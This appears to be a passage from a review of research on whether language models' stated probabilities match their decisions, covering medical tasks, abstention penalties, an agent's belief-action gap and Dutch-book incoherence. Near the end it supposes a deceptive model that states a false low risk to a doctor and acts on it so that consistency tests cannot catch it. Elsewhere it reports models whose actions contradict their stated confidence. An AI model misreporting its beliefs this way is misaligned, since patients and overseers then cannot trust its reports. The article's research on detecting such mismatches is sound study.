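where U(a) is the expected utility of action *a* under the agent's belief, and C is a convex penalty that makes room for noise or habit. One choice of C penalises departures from a default policy, much as developers do when they train models on rewards. Yamin and colleagues prove that an honest agent of this kind meets both conditions. They also prove a near-converse: if a model's reports and decisions meet both, some such agent who truly held the stated beliefs could have produced them. Neither condition is enough alone. A model that stated random numbers and took random actions would pass the first.

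### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four tasks, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. They used patient records for the structural heart disease and diabetes tasks. For the other two, they used a paediatric expert's probability models of children brought in with fever or persistent crying.

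The decisions added information about the truth beyond the stated probability in all 16 combinations of model and task. To measure how much, the researchers trained one program to predict the disease from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from both the probability and the decision. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error, averaged over the four tasks, and the average smallest step in the index.

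| Model | Reduction in error | 95% interval | Smallest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | 0.112 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 0.074 |

For the three stronger set-ups, the stated probability contained most of the information about the patient that the decisions did. The results varied widely between tasks. On heart disease, adding the decision reduced the error by 16.3% on average across models. On diabetes, it hardly helped for three of the set-ups but reduced Llama's error by about 30%. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't make them pass the test, as expected, since rescaling a number can't add information.

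The second condition held more often. Choices shifted clearly in the right direction in 9 of the 16 combinations, while in six others the evidence was compatible with no shift between some levels of stated probability. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition. A model can do well on one condition and badly on the other. On the crying task, Llama's smallest shift between levels (0.266) was larger than that of any other combination, but its decisions also carried the most extra information.

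Llama's stated probabilities were less stable too. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the number would be scored by squared error changed the probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek about as much as repeating the same prompt did. Llama's changed substantially more.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder examined whether one hidden degree of belief per case can account for many different answers. They used three prompts to get a likelihood, one as a number, one as a choice among five ranges and one as a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". They used another 13 to get decisions. They fitted the link between the hidden belief and each answer on some of the 500 cases in each area, then tested it on others. They inferred the belief from the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions, and also inferred it from the decisions to predict the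 likelihood answers.

This account fitted the most capable models' answers well. Its predictions ordered most pairs of cases correctly and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. The researchers also fitted the links on two areas and two ways of posing a decision, then tested them on the third area and the third way. The predictions remained highly accurate for the best models but got significantly worse for weaker ones.

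One stated probability gives over 90% of this predictive performance, counting only performance above chance. For example, if the full set of other answers orders 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone orders 87%, the share is (0.87 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.925. For weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary of the model's belief, and that belief was only loosely related to the model's decisions.

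Twelve of the decision prompts test whether the size of the number means anything, as well as the order. They pose the same choice in three ways. In the kidney disease task, for instance, a prompt can tell the model to

- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%
- treat a missed case as four times as costly as a needless screening
- consider a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

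With a belief of p, the bet is worth 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1, which is positive when p is above 0.20. The costs in the second prompt give the same threshold, so a model with a belief of 0.25 should say yes all three times. Other versions have thresholds of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.333.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the belief at which each model switched from no to yes. GPT-5.6 Terra switched close to the instructed thresholds, with little difference between the three framings. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B followed the thresholds less closely. Weaker models often needed a higher belief to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action under another framing. Their choices still varied with the hidden number, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't hold them as probabilities. Reluctance to gamble could also explain the result for bets. In either case, a user could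 rely on a weaker model's stated probabilities to rank patients by risk, but couldn't predict from a stated 0.25 whether the model would accept a bet with a 20% threshold.

A model's stated probability depends partly on the reasoning it writes first. Smolin and Wilder examined how this affects decisions in a further experiment with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They generated 20 passages of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each. Answers given after the same passage generally predicted each other better than answers given after different passages did, sometimes by a large margin. Answers from different passages still had some predictive value, so a model's runs share part of their belief.

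This complicates the medical results, because Yamin and colleagues took the probability and the decision from separate conversations. If the model used a symptom in one conversation but missed it in the other, the decision would carry information that the stated probability didn't, even if each output faithfully reflected the model's belief in that conversation. A program that gets a probability from one request and a decision from the next has the same problem.

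### Models that answer whatever the penalty

Stated probabilities match decisions less well in tests where the model decides whether to answer at all. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, with λ between 0.1 and 100. To maximise its expected score, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

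The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Wang and colleagues checked how often each model's decisions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, matched the rule applied to its own stated confidence. With penalties of 10 or more, the match rate ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 0.67, far below the level required to answer, but it followed the rule only 26% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

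Having a program apply the rule for the model raised GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved, but all still scored below 0, the score for never answering. Their stated confidence was too high, so they lost points even when the program followed it exactly.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's real confidence might fit its decisions better than the number it states. But that confidence would have to be at least 0.99 to justify answering at a penalty of 100. A strong habit of answering seems a more likely explanation, but the two conditions of Yamin and colleagues can't detect one because they allow for any preferences, including a preference for answering whatever the penalty. A model that always answers passes both conditions, because its decision carries no information about the truth and never shifts in the wrong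 direction.

*Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of models playing a game with hidden information, describes concurrent work in which models' actions often contradicted their separately stated confidence. These contradictions occurred when models bet on prediction markets, decided whether to use a tool, and responded to users who challenged their answers.

These findings are compatible with the good results for GPT-5.6 Terra. Its decisions were about patients, players and experiments, with thresholds of at most 33.3%, and the prompt presented two options as equals. Deciding whether to withhold its own answer is a different task for a model, and exam-style training rewards models for always answering, though the larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. A model's stated probability may therefore predict its decisions well in one kind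 of task and badly in another.

### The belief-action gap in an agent

An agent, a model that takes a series of actions in some environment, can fail because it is mistaken about its situation, pursues the wrong outcome or doesn't act on correct beliefs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate these causes in a simple game. The open model gpt-oss-20b received a map drawn in text and moved one cell at a time to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal.

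The researchers used probes of the model's activity to estimate its belief about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They then used its moves to infer how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move under the estimated belief minus the expected value of the move the model chose. Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.8 to cell A and 0.2 to cell B. Moving up is worth 1 in A and 0 in B, and moving left is worth the reverse. Up has an expected value of 0.8 and left has 0.2, so a model that moves left has a gap of 0.6. If the model knew its position for certain, it could always choose the move worth 1, which is 0.2 more than the expected value of moving up.

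Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning and 0.268 when the model reasoned first. The estimated belief became less precise, with the probes identifying the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the actions more consistent with the belief without making the belief more precise.

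The size of that improvement is uncertain because both quantities used to calculate the gap are estimates. Before reasoning, the inferred values predicted the model's move in new situations only 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. After reasoning, they predicted it 45.2% of the time. Some of the gap before reasoning may therefore exist because the inferred values described the model poorly. The drop in the probes' accuracy could also mean that the last few tokens of reasoning carry less information about position, even if the model could still retrieve that information from the map.

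The model's own reports are more direct evidence. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and still moved that way. The moves were sampled at temperature 0.7, so an occasional bad move could be due to chance. But the researchers also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned and how it answered six questions about its situation. Of 682 changes in the favoured move, only 14 coincided with a change in whether any of those answers was correct.

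Inserting text into the model's reasoning could change its move without adding any new evidence. When the researchers inserted a sentence asserting that the second-favourite move was correct, the model always switched to that move if its eventual move had a probability below 0.7 at that point. If that probability was at least 0.95, the model switched 62.5% of the time. Inserting a neutral sentence changed the favoured move in 9.6% of cases. If asked where the walls were, this agent would often answer correctly, but its answer would do little to predict its next step.

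### Probabilities that don't add up

Stated probabilities can also conflict with each other. If a model gives "he was born in 1958" a probability of 0.40 and "he was not born in 1958" a probability of 0.70, the two add up to 1.10, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one of the statements is true. Suppose the model will buy a ticket for each statement at a price in points equal to the probability it stated, and each ticket pays 1 point if its statement is true. Someone could sell the model both tickets for 1.10 points and pay out 1, making 0.10 points whatever the composer's birth year.

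Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows a Dutch book if and only if no single probability distribution fits them all. Probabilities are called coherent when a single distribution does fit them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence as the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked, which is 0.10 / 2 = 0.05 in this example. The paper shows that this equals the size of the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any one probability. Here, lowering each probability by 0.05, from 0.40 to 0.35 and from 0.70 to 0.65, is enough.

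The study asked 15 models about a stock's next-day return, for 100 pairs of stock and date. Each set had 14 questions, each in a separate conversation, covering four ranges of return and combinations of those ranges. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which sum to 0.7833, but gave the combined range 0.8167. Betting at these probabilities on the two parts and against the whole earns 0.0334 whatever the return, or about 0.011 per unit when divided across the three bets.

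The average profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. For GPT-OSS-120B, irrelevant remarks raised the profit, sometimes about tenfold. A requester's gut feeling of "around 70%" and a statement of optimism raised it the most. The model gave identical answers in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so chance variation was not the main cause. Asking all 14 questions in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence, so the model could make its probabilities consistent when it saw the related questions together.

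How a researcher obtains the probability also matters. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 texts, each fitting exactly one of three labels, to compare Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. For Qwen, they used both its stated probabilities and the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its first token. For each text and label, they asked whether the label applied and whether it did not. The table shows how far the two probabilities were from adding up to 1, and how many of the 480 question pairs received the same verdict twice.

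| Source of the probability | Average miss | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |

Qwen's stated probabilities tended to add up to too much and its token probabilities to too little, which means that much of the incoherence comes from how the probabilities were obtained. Qwen answered without reasoning, and Li and colleagues cite work in which GPT-5 did almost perfectly on this kind of test.

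*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a reason to expect a model's probabilities to conflict when a question is asked in different ways. Suppose two groups of writers disagree about the composer's birth year and write in different styles. A model trained to predict text should give 1958 a higher probability when the question is in the style of the group that believes it. If the probabilities are 0.80 in one style and 0.20 in the other, buying a ticket that pays 1 if the year is 1958 for 0.20 and selling the same ticket for 0.80 guarantees a profit of 0.60. Both probabilities are correct predictions of text, but the user's choice of style is not evidence of when the composer was born. In tests of four small models' token probabilities, bets between a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format earned between 0.02 and 0.15 per unit on average.

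A coherent report can still be uninformative or unfaithful. A model that gave every label a probability of one third and every negation two thirds would pass all the checks by Li and colleagues without conveying anything about the text. Dragonevskiy found that Qwen2.5-7B looked almost perfectly coherent within one format partly because its probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1. When he trained a smaller model to avoid Dutch books, in two of the four runs it became coherent but scored at about chance level on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Adding a Brier penalty on facts with known answers largely prevented this.

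A model's stated probabilities can be incoherent and still report its beliefs accurately, because the beliefs themselves may violate the rules of probability, as people's often do. Yamin and colleagues tested coherence by checking whether a model's probability of disease equalled the average of its probabilities for different groups of patients, weighted by how likely the patient was to be in each group. Models that did well on the two behavioural conditions did not necessarily do well on this test.

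### Errors that reports and decisions share

The model with the copied misprint would pass all these tests if it also gave a probability of 0.05 that the year is wrong. Only a comparison with the facts, such as calibration or a Brier score, would reveal the error.

A deceptive model could also pass. To convince a doctor that a patient's risk was low, it could state 0.05 and then choose every action as if that were the risk. Yamin and colleagues accept that their tests wouldn't rule this out, and describe a pass as a failure to disprove the report rather than proof that the model holds the belief.

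Written reasoning creates a milder ambiguity. Smolin and Wilder told their models to reason before every answer, so a model could have estimated a probability in its reasoning and then compared it with the threshold in its instructions. The stated probability would then predict the decision because both came from the same written calculation. That is enough for a user who wants to know what the model will do after reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about decisions the model makes without reasoning.

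The medical tasks and the latent-belief study also used only questions with two possible truths, such as ill or well. The composer has four possible birth years, and bets on 1958 alone can't test how the model divides the remaining 0.60. Even if each year were tested separately, a model could accept and decline bets exactly as its stated probabilities implied while those four probabilities added up to more than 1. Jev's probabilities for three labels, only one of which could apply, added up to 1.14 on average.
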